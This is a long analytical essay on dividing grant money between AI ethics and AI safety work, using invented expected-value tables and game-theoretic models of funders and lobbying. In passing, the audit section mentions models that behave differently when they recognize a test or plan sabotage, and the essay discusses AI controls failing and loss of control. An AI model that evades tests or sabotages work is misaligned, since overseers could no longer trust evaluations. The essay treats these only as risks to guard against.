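In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms from AI could build up and reinforce one another until society could no longer withstand a shock, so a catastrophe need not begin with a superintelligent machine seizing power. For example, manipulated news might weaken trust in elections while surveillance silences critics and automated attacks damage the economy. A crisis that a healthier society would have survived could then cause a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár have since asked whether today's biased algorithms and a future loss of control could be studied as points on one continuum, along which people gradually lose power over their own lives.

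If Kasirzadeh is right, the running model undervalues ethics work. The model gives ethics work a value of 5 whether or not catastrophic AGI is built, and that value should include preventing a collapse that could happen without AGI. If that prevention is worth as much as everything else ethics work achieves, the value doubles to 10, and the safety share falls to 33 percent at a *p* of 10 percent.

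A slow decline could also make AGI more dangerous. Suppose 30 percent of the benefit attributed to safety work in the model depends on keeping society strong enough to control AGI, and only ethics work does this. With logarithmic returns, the best safety share is then 0.7 × 50*p* / (50*p* + 5), the same formula as when safety work needs ethics work. If *p* is 10 percent, a funder who accepts either argument for the 30 percent should give safety 35 percent of the budget.

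The accumulation argument is weakest in its claim that harms reinforce each other faster than people repair them. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and long periods of official lying, and nobody has shown where the point of no return lies. The argument also supports some ethics projects much more than others, so a grant doesn't count as preventing catastrophe just because it funds AI ethics. An unfair algorithm that sets insurance prices hurts many people, but it's hard to see how it would bring down a government. The case is stronger for work on election fraud or the concentration of power.

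### Safety work that speeds up AI

Safety research may also help companies build more capable AI. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to teach it what they want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success attracted a lot of investment to the field. Companies would probably have found another way to make chatbots useful, so the method may have saved them only months, but even months can matter if safety work has to finish before AGI arrives.

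This possibility makes direct safety work less valuable. If faster progress cancels 40 percent of its benefit, the 50 in the original formula becomes 30, and the safety share at a *p* of 10 percent falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. The loss will vary between projects. Research that makes agents more reliable is very valuable to the companies selling them, more so than a test for whether an agent hides its mistakes.

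Ethics work can speed up AI as well. A hospital that refuses to buy a diagnostic system because it works badly for Black patients may buy it once researchers fix the problem. That helps the patients and brings the developer more revenue, some of which may pay for more capable models. A funder who marks down safety projects for helping AI companies should mark down ethics projects for the same reason.

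## Which measures are worth funding whether or not catastrophic AGI is built?

Funders decide which particular measures to pay for, such as an audit, a law or a training program, as well as how much money to give each field. Some of these measures would do good whether or not catastrophic AGI is coming, so a funder who can't settle on a value for *p* may still be able to choose them with some confidence.

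### How measures do in each world

Some measures help whether or not catastrophic AGI is coming. Others help in only one case and either do nothing or cause harm in the other. In the running model, ethics work helps in both cases, while safety work helps only if catastrophic AGI is coming. The table adds invented values for independent audits of AI companies and for legal limits on open models, which anyone can download and modify.

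| Measure | Value if catastrophic AGI is coming | Value if it isn't | Expected value at *p* = 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics work | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Safety work | 50 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Independent audits | 20 | 4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Limits on open models | 100 | −10 | −4.5 | 1 | 12 |

If returns are constant, ethics work is the best buy when *p* is below about 6 percent, audits between 6 and 12 percent, safety work between 12 and 17 percent, and limits on open models above 17 percent.

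Helping in both worlds therefore isn't enough to make a measure worth funding. A measure worth 1 in each world would do no harm in either, but the same money would do five times as much good if spent on AI ethics. A measure that does harm in one world can still be the best choice if it does enough good in the other.

The advantage of audits is clearer when returns diminish. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so the funder divides her money among ethics, safety and audits in proportion to their expected value. As *p* rises from 1 to 50 percent, safety's share grows from 5 to 60 percent, but the share for audits falls only from 43 to 29 percent. She could therefore commit a quarter of her budget to audits before deciding how likely catastrophic AGI is.

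### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for choosing measures in roughly this way in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, over decades and with people still in control. In that case, the most important harms would come from people and organizations using AI for their own ends, and would include entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance and a weaker free press. AI ethics deals with most of these harms.

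The paper "AI as Normal Technology" argues that governments can't simply compromise between treating AI as a normal technology and preparing for superintelligence, because a defense against one danger can make another worse. Requiring a license to build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, the requirement would leave a few companies in control of the market. In a later guide on their newsletter, its authors, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, write that if they're wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. That is a reason to check how each policy would work in both cases instead of designing it for a future halfway between them.

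Narayanan and Kapoor's essay recommends policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. One such policy is to fund better evidence. Researchers know little about how criminals use AI, for example, and the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't cover. The essay calls for more research on such questions, including joint projects between people who disagree about the risks.

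The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to become far more capable than people within about a decade, objected that research already favors the normal view. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says conference papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. Roytburg and Miller counted about as many safety papers as ethics papers, but they defined safety much more broadly, so both claims could be true.

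Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They think some resilience measures would help however AI develops, such as protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government, and building early-warning systems. Others, such as encouraging open models and dividing authority among several regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but make a superintelligence harder to control. They would cautiously pursue these too, and be ready to change course. Encouraging open models seems to fail that last condition, since a published model can't be recalled if they turn out to be wrong.

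In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he accepted their view of its economic effects but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action, such as preventing companies from selling products that are too dangerous. In their reply, a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, they call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification should be.

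Kapoor and Narayanan's example of resilience is the response to early computer worms, which spread across the internet and did billions of dollars of damage. Software companies paid people to report bugs, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at fixing flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. Society was able to learn from those attacks because it recovered from each of them, and it may not recover from an attack by a highly capable AI.

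### Are "speculative" risks different?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. They don't consider nuclear war speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to reveal whether it will happen.

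The AI Futures Project took this as advice to give speculative risks low priority, although the essay doesn't explicitly say so. It replied that the two kinds of risk aren't so different. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 percent, so forecasters have no agreed method for estimating that risk either. The claim that AI will erode social trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously, is also a matter of judgment.

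The AI Futures Project also compared their reasoning to reactions to COVID-19 in March 2020. Some people noted how fast the virus was spreading in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others thought this prediction required too many unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread equally well elsewhere. The AI Futures Project objects to treating deep uncertainty about a danger as evidence of safety. COVID-19 is a favorable example for its side, since many feared disasters never happened. But the objection is right, because a 2 percent chance of disaster isn't zero, even if someone may soon learn more.

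The distinction does help a funder decide what to fund. Research is worth funding if it could show whether a risk is real, but whether she can wait for the answer depends on how long the remedy takes. Governments could have waited for better measurements of the asteroid YR4 if a spacecraft to deflect it had taken two years to build, but if the work had taken seven, they would have had to start at once or accept the risk.

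*Converging Risks* (2026), from the think tank Federation of American Scientists, advises policymakers to ask what evidence would support or challenge a claimed risk, whether that evidence will arrive in time for them to change course, and whether they can get it sooner. The report was funded by the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter.

### What both camps would support

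In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI Futures Project's forecasters published a joint statement in Asterisk titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* is the project's scenario of a rapid rise to superintelligence.

They agree that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. Current AI should not autonomously control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decision-making. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also agree that secret, rapid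 improvement in AI would be dangerous, and that AI's spread through the economy is generally good.

They still disagree about where AI is heading. The forecasters' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply, ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. They also think people can manage AI with controls that don't depend on alignment, while the forecasters expect those controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman.

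The Federation of American Scientists adds a third camp, which sees AI as a mirage of overhyped products and a financial bubble. Its concerns include fraud, wasted investment and governments buying systems that don't work. The Federation thinks all three camps could support better testing, more transparency and more expertise in government. The mirage camp might want an audit to expose a false sales claim, while someone who fears superintelligence might want it to reveal a dangerous ability.

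These measures have been hard to win despite agreement on them. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers. They blame a system of government with too many points at which a decision can be blocked. They also note that resilience requires many agencies to work together, whereas a president can impose some restrictions alone. California and New York have passed transparency laws, so state governments may be a better target for a donor who wants results soon.

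### Independent audits in both worlds

Suppose first that AI is a normal technology. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting what doctors had already noticed. An outside auditor with access to the inputs could have spotted the mistake before any hospital relied on the tool.

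*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that auditors check whether an AI company's plans for handling dangers are adequate and whether the company is following them. If catastrophic AGI is coming, an auditor might find that a company had skipped a promised test, or that its AI was automating research much faster than the public knew. Lawmakers or regulators could then act before the company released the model or used it to build a more powerful one.

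Audits might achieve much less than this. Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and a regulator may ignore a bad result or lack the power to act on it. The Federation of American Scientists warns of "dashboard theater", in which governments track risks without connecting the measurements to any decision. At a *p* of 10 percent, audits are a better buy than ethics or safety work only if they are worth at least 14 when catastrophic AGI is coming. If they were worth 8, they would not be the best buy at any value of *p*.

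A review of the sepsis tool would do little to reveal whether a model is planning sabotage. A funder who wants audits to help whether or not catastrophic AGI is built should therefore favor work that is useful in both cases, such as legal rights of access, protection for whistleblowers, training for auditors and research on tests that models can't easily recognize. A foundation can fund these, though only a government can make audits compulsory.

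### Limits on open models

If AI is a normal technology, limits on open models would leave hospitals and small companies with fewer suppliers, and researchers outside the largest companies would lose the access they need to study how models fail. More products would also depend on the same few models, so one flaw could expose them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when worms could spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

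They also object on principle that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The AI Futures Project asks whether rules against AI bias would meet that standard. Many probably wouldn't if everyone had to share the beliefs behind them. But supporters of these rules can usually point to people whom a system has already harmed, which makes the rules easier to justify than those based on the risk of a future superintelligence.

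If catastrophic AGI is coming, limits on access to AI models could keep a dangerous one away from people who would misuse it or fail to contain it. But Kapoor and Narayanan say that the best open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, and AI has no scarce physical ingredient like the enriched uranium that makes nuclear weapons easier to control. To delay access by more than a few months, governments would have to restrict what researchers share and perhaps where they work, and persuade other countries to do the same.

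The AI Futures Project prefers rules for large companies, or treaties between countries, to a ban on open models that leaves companies unregulated. It expects company models to become dangerous long before open ones. It says these rules or treaties would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control. That seems right for limits on what the largest companies may build, but not for a license that only those companies can afford.

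It also argues that spreading AI widely probably wouldn't help governments respond to a crisis. A government trying to tighten sanctions on terrorists quickly, for example, would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the risk of relying on a few institutions that might fail or abuse their power.

The value of 100 in the table therefore looks too high. If limits on open models were worth only 30 when catastrophic AGI is coming, they would do more harm than good on average unless *p* were above 25 percent, and direct safety work would be a better use of money at any *p*. Someone who thinks limits could prevent a disaster outright would choose a much higher number.

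Briefly delaying a model's general release does better whether or not catastrophic AGI is built. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a developer whose model could help attackers should first give it to trusted defenders, such as power grid operators, so they can find and fix weaknesses before everyone else gets access. The delay would hold back some beneficial uses, so the Federation wants clear criteria and scheduled reviews. Kapoor and Narayanan have said that voluntary testing before release could also give defenders time, if companies and the government do it well.

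### When the agreed measures are too weak

Measures that both camps accept tend to require little sacrifice from anyone, and there is no reason to expect them to be enough to prevent a catastrophe. In the running model, a funder who puts *p* at 20 percent but buys only audits gets an expected value of 7.2 per unit, compared with 10 from safety work. If catastrophic AGI is coming, she gets 20 per unit instead of 50.

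The AI Futures Project compares Narayanan and Kapoor's defenses to precautions that stop ordinary hackers but not Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Controls are valuable while AI is near human level because they buy time, but the group doesn't expect them to contain a superintelligence. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. The summer's agent hacks suggest it's harder than they thought, though those agents were nowhere near superintelligent.

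Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to prepare for it by gathering information, hiring experts and protecting whistleblowers. Some of this would be very little work for companies. They estimate that a reporting rule the American government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also suggest rules that take effect only after a specific event, such as a model showing a dangerous ability.

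Whether to wait for a warning depends on *p* and on how reliable the warning is. Suppose a government prepares limits on open models but imposes them only after a warning. If catastrophic AGI is coming, the warning has a 50 percent chance of arriving in time. If it isn't, there is a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. With the values in the table, the prepared limits are worth 4.1 at a *p* of 10 percent, compared with 1 for imposing them now. Waiting is better when *p* is below about 15 percent. If the chance of a timely warning is only 20 percent, that threshold falls to about 10 percent.

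Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Before then, they think governments should spend almost unlimited money on preparation, even on measures with a 95 percent chance of being wasted, because the stakes are so high. But high stakes don't justify funding such a measure from a fixed budget if another project has a 20 percent chance of doing the same amount of good for the same price.

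Hospitals with good backups recover faster from a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI is behind it, and screening orders for synthetic DNA makes any biological attack harder. The Federation of American Scientists recommends both measures, but warns against using resilience as an excuse to tolerate preventable dangers. Resilience is also limited because recovery requires survivors who still control their institutions. Protecting against extinction or a permanent loss of control therefore requires funding prevention, including some work that will be wasted if catastrophic AGI never comes.

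## How should a funder act when others are choosing too?

In the model so far, other people's spending is fixed, or safety work displaces it at a constant rate. But other funders can see a grant and change their own grants in response. Some want the opposite division of the money, and when the two fields campaign over the same law, each may spend mainly to defeat the other.

### Two funders

Funder 1 has 200 to spend and puts *p* at 15 percent. With logarithmic returns, its ideal safety share is 60 percent. Funder 2 has 100 and puts *p* at 2.5 percent, so its ideal safety share is 20 percent. Both care about how the combined 300 is divided, because a project does the same good whoever pays for it. Funder 1 therefore wants safety to have 180 in total, and funder 2 wants it to have 60.

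Suppose each funder starts by dividing its own money according to its ideal. Funder 1 gives safety 120 and funder 2 gives 20, for a total of 140. Funder 1 thinks this is too little and moves another 40 to safety. Funder 2 thinks safety now has far too much, so it moves its 20 to ethics, and funder 1 replaces that 20. Safety then has 180, all from funder 1, and ethics has 120, including 20 from funder 1. Funder 1 has the division it wants, and funder 2 has no safety money left to withdraw, so neither can do better by changing only its own grants. This is called a Nash equilibrium.

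Now funder 2 raises another 20 and gives it to ethics. The total is 320, and 60 percent of that is 192, so funder 1 moves 12 of its own money from ethics to safety. Ethics gains only 8 from a gift of 20. It would also have gained 8 if funder 2 had given the 20 to safety, because funder 1 would then have moved 8 from safety to ethics.

The economists Bergstrom, Blume and Varian analyzed this kind of offsetting in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). In their model, people divide their income between their own consumption and a public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it. Suppose Ann and Ben both contribute, and $10 of Ann's income goes to Ben instead. If Ann gives $10 less and Ben gives $10 more, both consume as much as before and the public good gets the same total, so neither has a reason to change their contribution further. A small redistribution among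 contributors therefore doesn't affect the total, but a larger one does because somebody stops contributing.

Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that the result also holds when people give to different causes, if a shared cause links them. Here, both funders give to ethics. If 20 of funder 1's budget went to funder 2, funder 1 would spend its remaining 180 on safety and funder 2 would spend 120 on ethics, so total spending on each cause would stay the same. If 30 went to funder 2, safety would fall to 170, because funder 1 had only 20 in ethics to withdraw.

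Funder 2 might do better to argue with funder 1 than to outspend it. Persuading funder 1 to aim for a safety share of 57 percent instead of 60 would move 9 to ethics, more than another gift of 20 would.

### When the other funder doesn't offset the gift

Funder 1 can offset new ethics money only while it still has ethics grants to cut. Once funder 2 has added about 33 to ethics, funder 1 is giving everything to safety, and each further dollar from funder 2 raises the ethics total by a full dollar. An extra gift of 60 from funder 2 would raise the ethics total by 40.

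Funder 1 might also not respond at all, in which case ethics gains the full 20. It may have promised its grants years ahead, or may not know what funder 2 is doing. It may care about its own grants as well as the total. Faias and colleagues describe the economist James Andreoni's version of the model, in which people get a "warm glow" from giving, so they don't treat another person's gift as a perfect replacement for their own. Funder 1 may also never have supported the kind of work that funder 2 is paying for. If funder 2 pays for lawsuits over biased welfare software and funder 1 funds only research, funder 1 has no similar grants to cut.

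The biggest safety and ethics funders mostly pay for different work, so a new ethics grant is probably more likely to displace money from another ethics funder than from a safety funder. The displaced money could go to another ethics project or leave AI altogether. Before making a grant, a funder can ask the applicant which other funders it has approached and what those funders would do if the grant came through.

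To avoid the offset, funder 2 would do better to make a promise than to keep its gift secret, because funder 1 would have good reason to resent the secrecy when it found out. Suppose funder 2 promises to add 20 to ethics if funder 1 leaves its own grants unchanged. By funder 2's values, the gift then does nearly twice as much good as it would if funder 1 offset it. Funder 1 still gets about 96 percent of the benefit it would get from offsetting. If funder 2 had a 50 percent chance of making the gift without the promise, the promise is worthwhile for funder 1 as long as it raises that chance above about 52 percent.

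### Why funders with different priorities specialize

A funder who considers the combined funding for safety and ethics will give to both fields only if the overall division matches its ideal. Otherwise, it could improve the division by moving some of its own money from one field to the other. If one such funder wants safety to receive 60 percent of the total and another wants 20 percent, the division can't match both ideals, so at least one of them must give to a single field.

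| Funder 1's budget | Funder 2's budget | Safety total | Ethics total | Who gives to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 180 | 120 | Funder 1 |
| 200 | 100 | 180 | 120 | Funder 1 |
| 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | Neither |
| 60 | 240 | 60 | 240 | Neither |
| 40 | 260 | 60 | 240 | Funder 2 |

A much richer funder gets exactly the division it wants. When the budgets are closer, both funders specialize, and the result lies between their ideals.

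Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, found the same pattern when people can also keep money for themselves. In their example, two people have opposite favorites between two public goods, and each cares twice as much about their favorite as about the other. If each has between a third and two thirds of the total income, each contributes only to their favorite. Nakagawa (2019), in *On the Maximum Number of Players Voluntarily Contributing to Two or More Public Goods*, extends this to larger groups. If there are two public goods and everyone's preferences differ, there will almost never be more than one person who gives to both, even in a group of a hundred.

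Foundations do divide their money, often because they can't see the total or want to keep some expertise in both fields. But a small donor should give everything to whichever field has less than her ideal share of the total. If safety has 80 percent of the money, a donor who thinks it should have 67 percent should give only to ethics, and one who thinks it should have 90 percent should give only to safety. Neither should split her own gift by her ideal percentages, because it is too small to bring the total to her ideal.

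Funders who agree on the split still have to coordinate their grants. If both wanted a safety share of 60 percent, many combinations of grants would produce it. Without talking, funder 1 might give 180 to safety, expecting funder 2 to cover ethics, while funder 2 put its whole 100 into safety too. They could prevent this by sharing their plans before making the grants.

### What fighting costs

Some spending is meant only to take something from the other side. Economists study such fights as contests. Suppose a government has $12 million for AI research, and an ethics group and a safety group are both lobbying for it. In the standard model, which Corchón sets out in *The theory of contests*, each side's share of the prize equals its share of the lobbying. If the prize is *V* and the two sides spend *x* and *y*, the first side ends up with

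*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

A side that spends *x* against the other's *y* should keep spending until another dollar of lobbying wins only one more dollar of the prize *V*, which happens when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. The two sides are alike, so *x* = *y*, and the condition becomes *V*/(4*x*) = 1. Each side therefore spends *V*/4, or $3 million. They split the $12 million evenly, as they would have if neither had lobbied, but together they have spent $6 million, half the prize, on lobbying.

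An agreement to spend less is hard to keep. If each side kept a promise to spend only $1 million, each would have $5 million left after costs. But if one side secretly spent about $2.5 million, it would end up with $6.1 million and the other with $2.5 million.

Adding a third equal contender increases the waste, because each spends two ninths of the prize and the three together spend two thirds. Lobbying wastes less when money has less influence on the result, and in one such version of Corchón's model, two contenders lose only a quarter of the prize. However, Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that people in laboratory contests commonly spend significantly more than the theory predicts, so the real losses could be larger.

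The contest model doesn't apply to most ethics and safety work. A test for deception doesn't make an audit of hiring software less useful, and very few papers in either field attack the other. Even lobbying has some value if it teaches lawmakers something. The prize may not be fixed either. Inside an AI company, the fairness and safety teams could jointly ask for computing power now used for capability research instead of competing for one small budget. The model is mostly a warning against funding campaigns whose main message is that the other field deserves less.

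### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes how people with conflicting values can do better by cooperating than by working against each other. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The gifts would largely cancel out. Both also think well of Oxfam, which fights poverty, so they agree to give it the combined $2,000 instead.

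The two sides don't need equal budgets. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000 to gun control, he could redirect $1,000 and still give it $9,000. The two sides also don't have to agree about who would win. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two $1,000 gifts together as worth $500 to their own side, and should accept the trade if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

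An ethics group and a safety group could make the same kind of deal. If the ethics group plans to spend $100,000 telling lawmakers that extinction is a distraction and the safety group plans to spend $100,000 on a rebuttal, they could instead spend the $200,000 on legal help for whistleblowers at AI companies.

In Ord's other main example, each person gives up something that matters more to the other. Victoria, a vegetarian, agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and in return her friend Paul, who cares about poverty, stops eating meat. Similarly, an AI safety group could support a right to appeal automated decisions in exchange for an ethics group dropping its objections to reporting rules for the largest models. If each measure is worth 10 to the side that wants it and is a loss of 2 to the other, each side has a net gain of 8.

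The two funders could also trade. Funder 1 already has its ideal division, so a small change would matter little to it. Moving 10 from safety to ethics would be as bad for funder 1 as losing 0.7 of the combined 300, but as good for funder 2 as adding about 16 to that total. Funder 2 could offer something in return, such as support for one of funder 1's bills. If the two disagree only about *p*, Ord would call this ordinary trade, because his definition of moral trade requires a difference in moral views, but the gains would be the same.

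For such a deal to work, each side has to believe that the other would otherwise have run its campaign, since a group could announce a hostile campaign just to be paid to drop it. Each side also has to be able to check that the other keeps its word. Victoria and Paul are close friends who check by asking each other once a year, and either can end the deal at any time. Ethics and safety groups trust each other much less. For example, Häggström accuses Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of AI safety, of quoting Geoffrey Hinton on the greater threat from superintelligence but cutting the end of the sentence, where Hinton said that bias and discrimination need urgent attention.

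The trade can also hurt people who had no part in it. If a foundation drops a campaign against biased policing software in return for help elsewhere, the people the software singles out are left worse off. A foundation that thinks those people have a right to a remedy should trade away only what belongs to it, such as its publicity budget.

### Backing one policy for different reasons

Trade requires each side to give something up, but sometimes both sides already want the same policy and disagree only about why. In 2021, Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps use incompletely theorized agreements, a term from constitutional law for agreeing on a specific action without settling the theory behind it. The countries behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights reached this kind of agreement.

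Such an agreement makes sense when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Both conditions seem to hold here, since experts still disagree widely about *p* while governments are writing AI rules.

One of Stix and Maas's examples is caution about publishing AI research that people could misuse. Someone in AI ethics might support this caution because criminals could use the research to exploit vulnerable people, while someone in AI safety might worry about where open publication will lead once AI is far more capable. Another example is a limit on technology that manipulates what people see and believe. An ethics group may want to protect privacy and free choice today, and a safety group may fear that some future government could use the technology to make its values permanent.

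Stix and Maas support their case with history. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between two leading nanotechnology researchers gave the field a reputation for irreconcilable division and may have reduced its political influence. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases suggest that cooperation is worthwhile, but they can't show how much it achieved, because the United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to sign a treaty.

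Stix and Maas admit that these agreements can break down. Two groups may support the same testing rule while AI is weak, then disagree when a model appears that only one of them considers dangerous. Agreeing quickly may also end a discussion that would have led both groups to a better policy. They think the worst result is agreement on something too vague to act on. A statement that developers should build AI responsibly doesn't commit anyone to specific action the way a certification scheme with named tests does. A funder should therefore read the wording of the proposed bill before paying for a joint campaign.

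### When neither camp can win alone

Suppose 30 of 100 legislators care mainly about present harms, another 30 care mainly about catastrophe, and the other 40 oppose any new AI rules. Neither group of 30 can pass a bill alone, but together they have 60 votes.

Each camp can spend its campaign money on a joint bill or on its own work. Its own work is worth 12 to it, whatever the other camp does. The joint bill is worth 30 to each camp if both campaign for it, and nothing if only one does.

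| | Safety camp joins | Safety camp works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics camp joins | 30 each | Ethics 0, safety 12 |
| Ethics camp works alone | Ethics 12, safety 0 | 12 each |

There are two equilibria. If both camps join, neither wants to leave. If both work alone, neither wants to join by itself, although both would be better off joining together. Distrust can keep them working alone even if they agree about the bill.

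A camp should join if it thinks the other has more than a 40 percent chance of joining, because 40 percent of 30 is 12. This threshold is harder to reach when more groups are needed. If a campaign requires six groups, and each of the other five has an 80 percent chance of joining, the chance that all five join is only about 33 percent. That is below 40 percent, so each group should work alone, even though each of the others is probably willing to join.

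A funder can help by pledging money to the joint campaign on the condition that a funder from the other camp pledges the same amount by a certain date. If no one does, the money goes back to the first funder's usual grants and little is lost. The two camps could also start with a small project, such as drafting one clause together, so that each side can learn whether the other does its part.

Better coordination won't help if the real obstacle is the political system. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the American system gives opponents too many chances to block a decision, the joint bill in the example is worth much less than 30, and working separately may make more sense.

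### People who want faster AI

Häggström says the quarrel between ethics and safety is hard to understand without considering a third camp, the accelerationists. They think the main danger is that caution and regulation will slow AI down and deprive people of its benefits. He names the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun as examples.

Any two of the three camps could join forces against the third, and Häggström finds examples or advocates of all three pairings. In a June 2023 public debate on whether AI threatens human existence, LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Häggström favors an alliance of ethics and safety because both want AI companies to be more careful.

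Torres argues that AI safety and accelerationism grew out of the same techno-optimistic movements, so safety advocates who now want to slow AI down will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think alignment is solved. Häggström used to find this absurd but now sees some evidence for it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk and kept racing, and for years many safety researchers avoided calling for a slowdown because they didn't want to seem hostile to technology.

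Torres has a good reason to be wary of a permanent merger, but it's a weaker reason to refuse help with a particular law. If the two camps win auditors the right to inspect AI models this year, auditors will still have that right even if the safety camp later changes sides. A funder can choose allies one issue at a time. Ethics and safety groups are natural partners on independent audits, but some ethics groups may be closer to the accelerationists on limits to open models.

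The contest model suggests that ethics and safety groups could gain by coordinating their lobbying. Suppose each values an audit law at $36 million, and an accelerationist group values blocking it equally. The law's chance of passing equals its supporters' share of total lobbying spending. If the ethics and safety groups decide separately, each counts only its own benefit and hopes the other will pay. Together they spend $9 million, their opponents also spend $9 million, and the law has a 50 percent chance. If they decide together, they spend $16 million, their opponents spend $8 million, and the chance rises to two thirds. With the spending split equally, each ally pays more than when they decide separately, but its expected benefit after spending is $2.5 million higher.

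The two camps have started to sign some of the same statements, such as the declaration that Whittaker endorsed and the joint statement of November 2025, though Narayanan says they are still generally unwilling to work together. Signing a statement takes little effort. A safety group that kept lobbying for a bill after lawmakers had removed the part about catastrophe would be stronger evidence of an alliance, as would an ethics group that kept lobbying after losing the part about bias.

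### What an ally can cost

An alliance can drive away a group's supporters if they dislike its new partner, as safety groups may already have found with American politicians who dislike campaigns against bias. In the legislature described above, if 10 of the 30 members who worry about catastrophe refused to vote for any bill that mentioned bias, the joint bill would get 50 votes and fail. An alliance does more damage when one side could have won alone. If a safety bill had 55 votes, and adding rules on bias lost it 10 and gained it 4, a bill that would have passed would fail with 49. Ethics groups run the same risk if their usual supporters see safety groups as a front for the AI companies.

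A joint campaign can also obscure what each side wants. A group known for exposing biased welfare software can point to victims and documents, and it has a clear demand. If its next campaign is about "AI risk" in general, a company might satisfy the public by announcing a safety team and leave the welfare software unchanged. Safety groups, in turn, worry that lawmakers will pass a rule on labeling synthetic images and believe they have dealt with AI.

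Both problems are smaller if the two camps support the same bill but each gives its own reasons for it. The ethics group can talk to legislators who care about discrimination, and the safety group can talk to those who care about national security. Häggström also advises safety advocates to rely less in public on the argument from vast numbers of future people. They can say that AI might kill people who are alive today, which doesn't require an ethicist to accept a disputed theory about future generations.

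A funder can write these limits into the grant by paying for work on one bill for one year, letting each group keep its own name and staff, and asking both to write down in advance which changes to the bill would make them withdraw. Before paying for an alliance, it should also count the likely votes for the separate bills and for the joint one.
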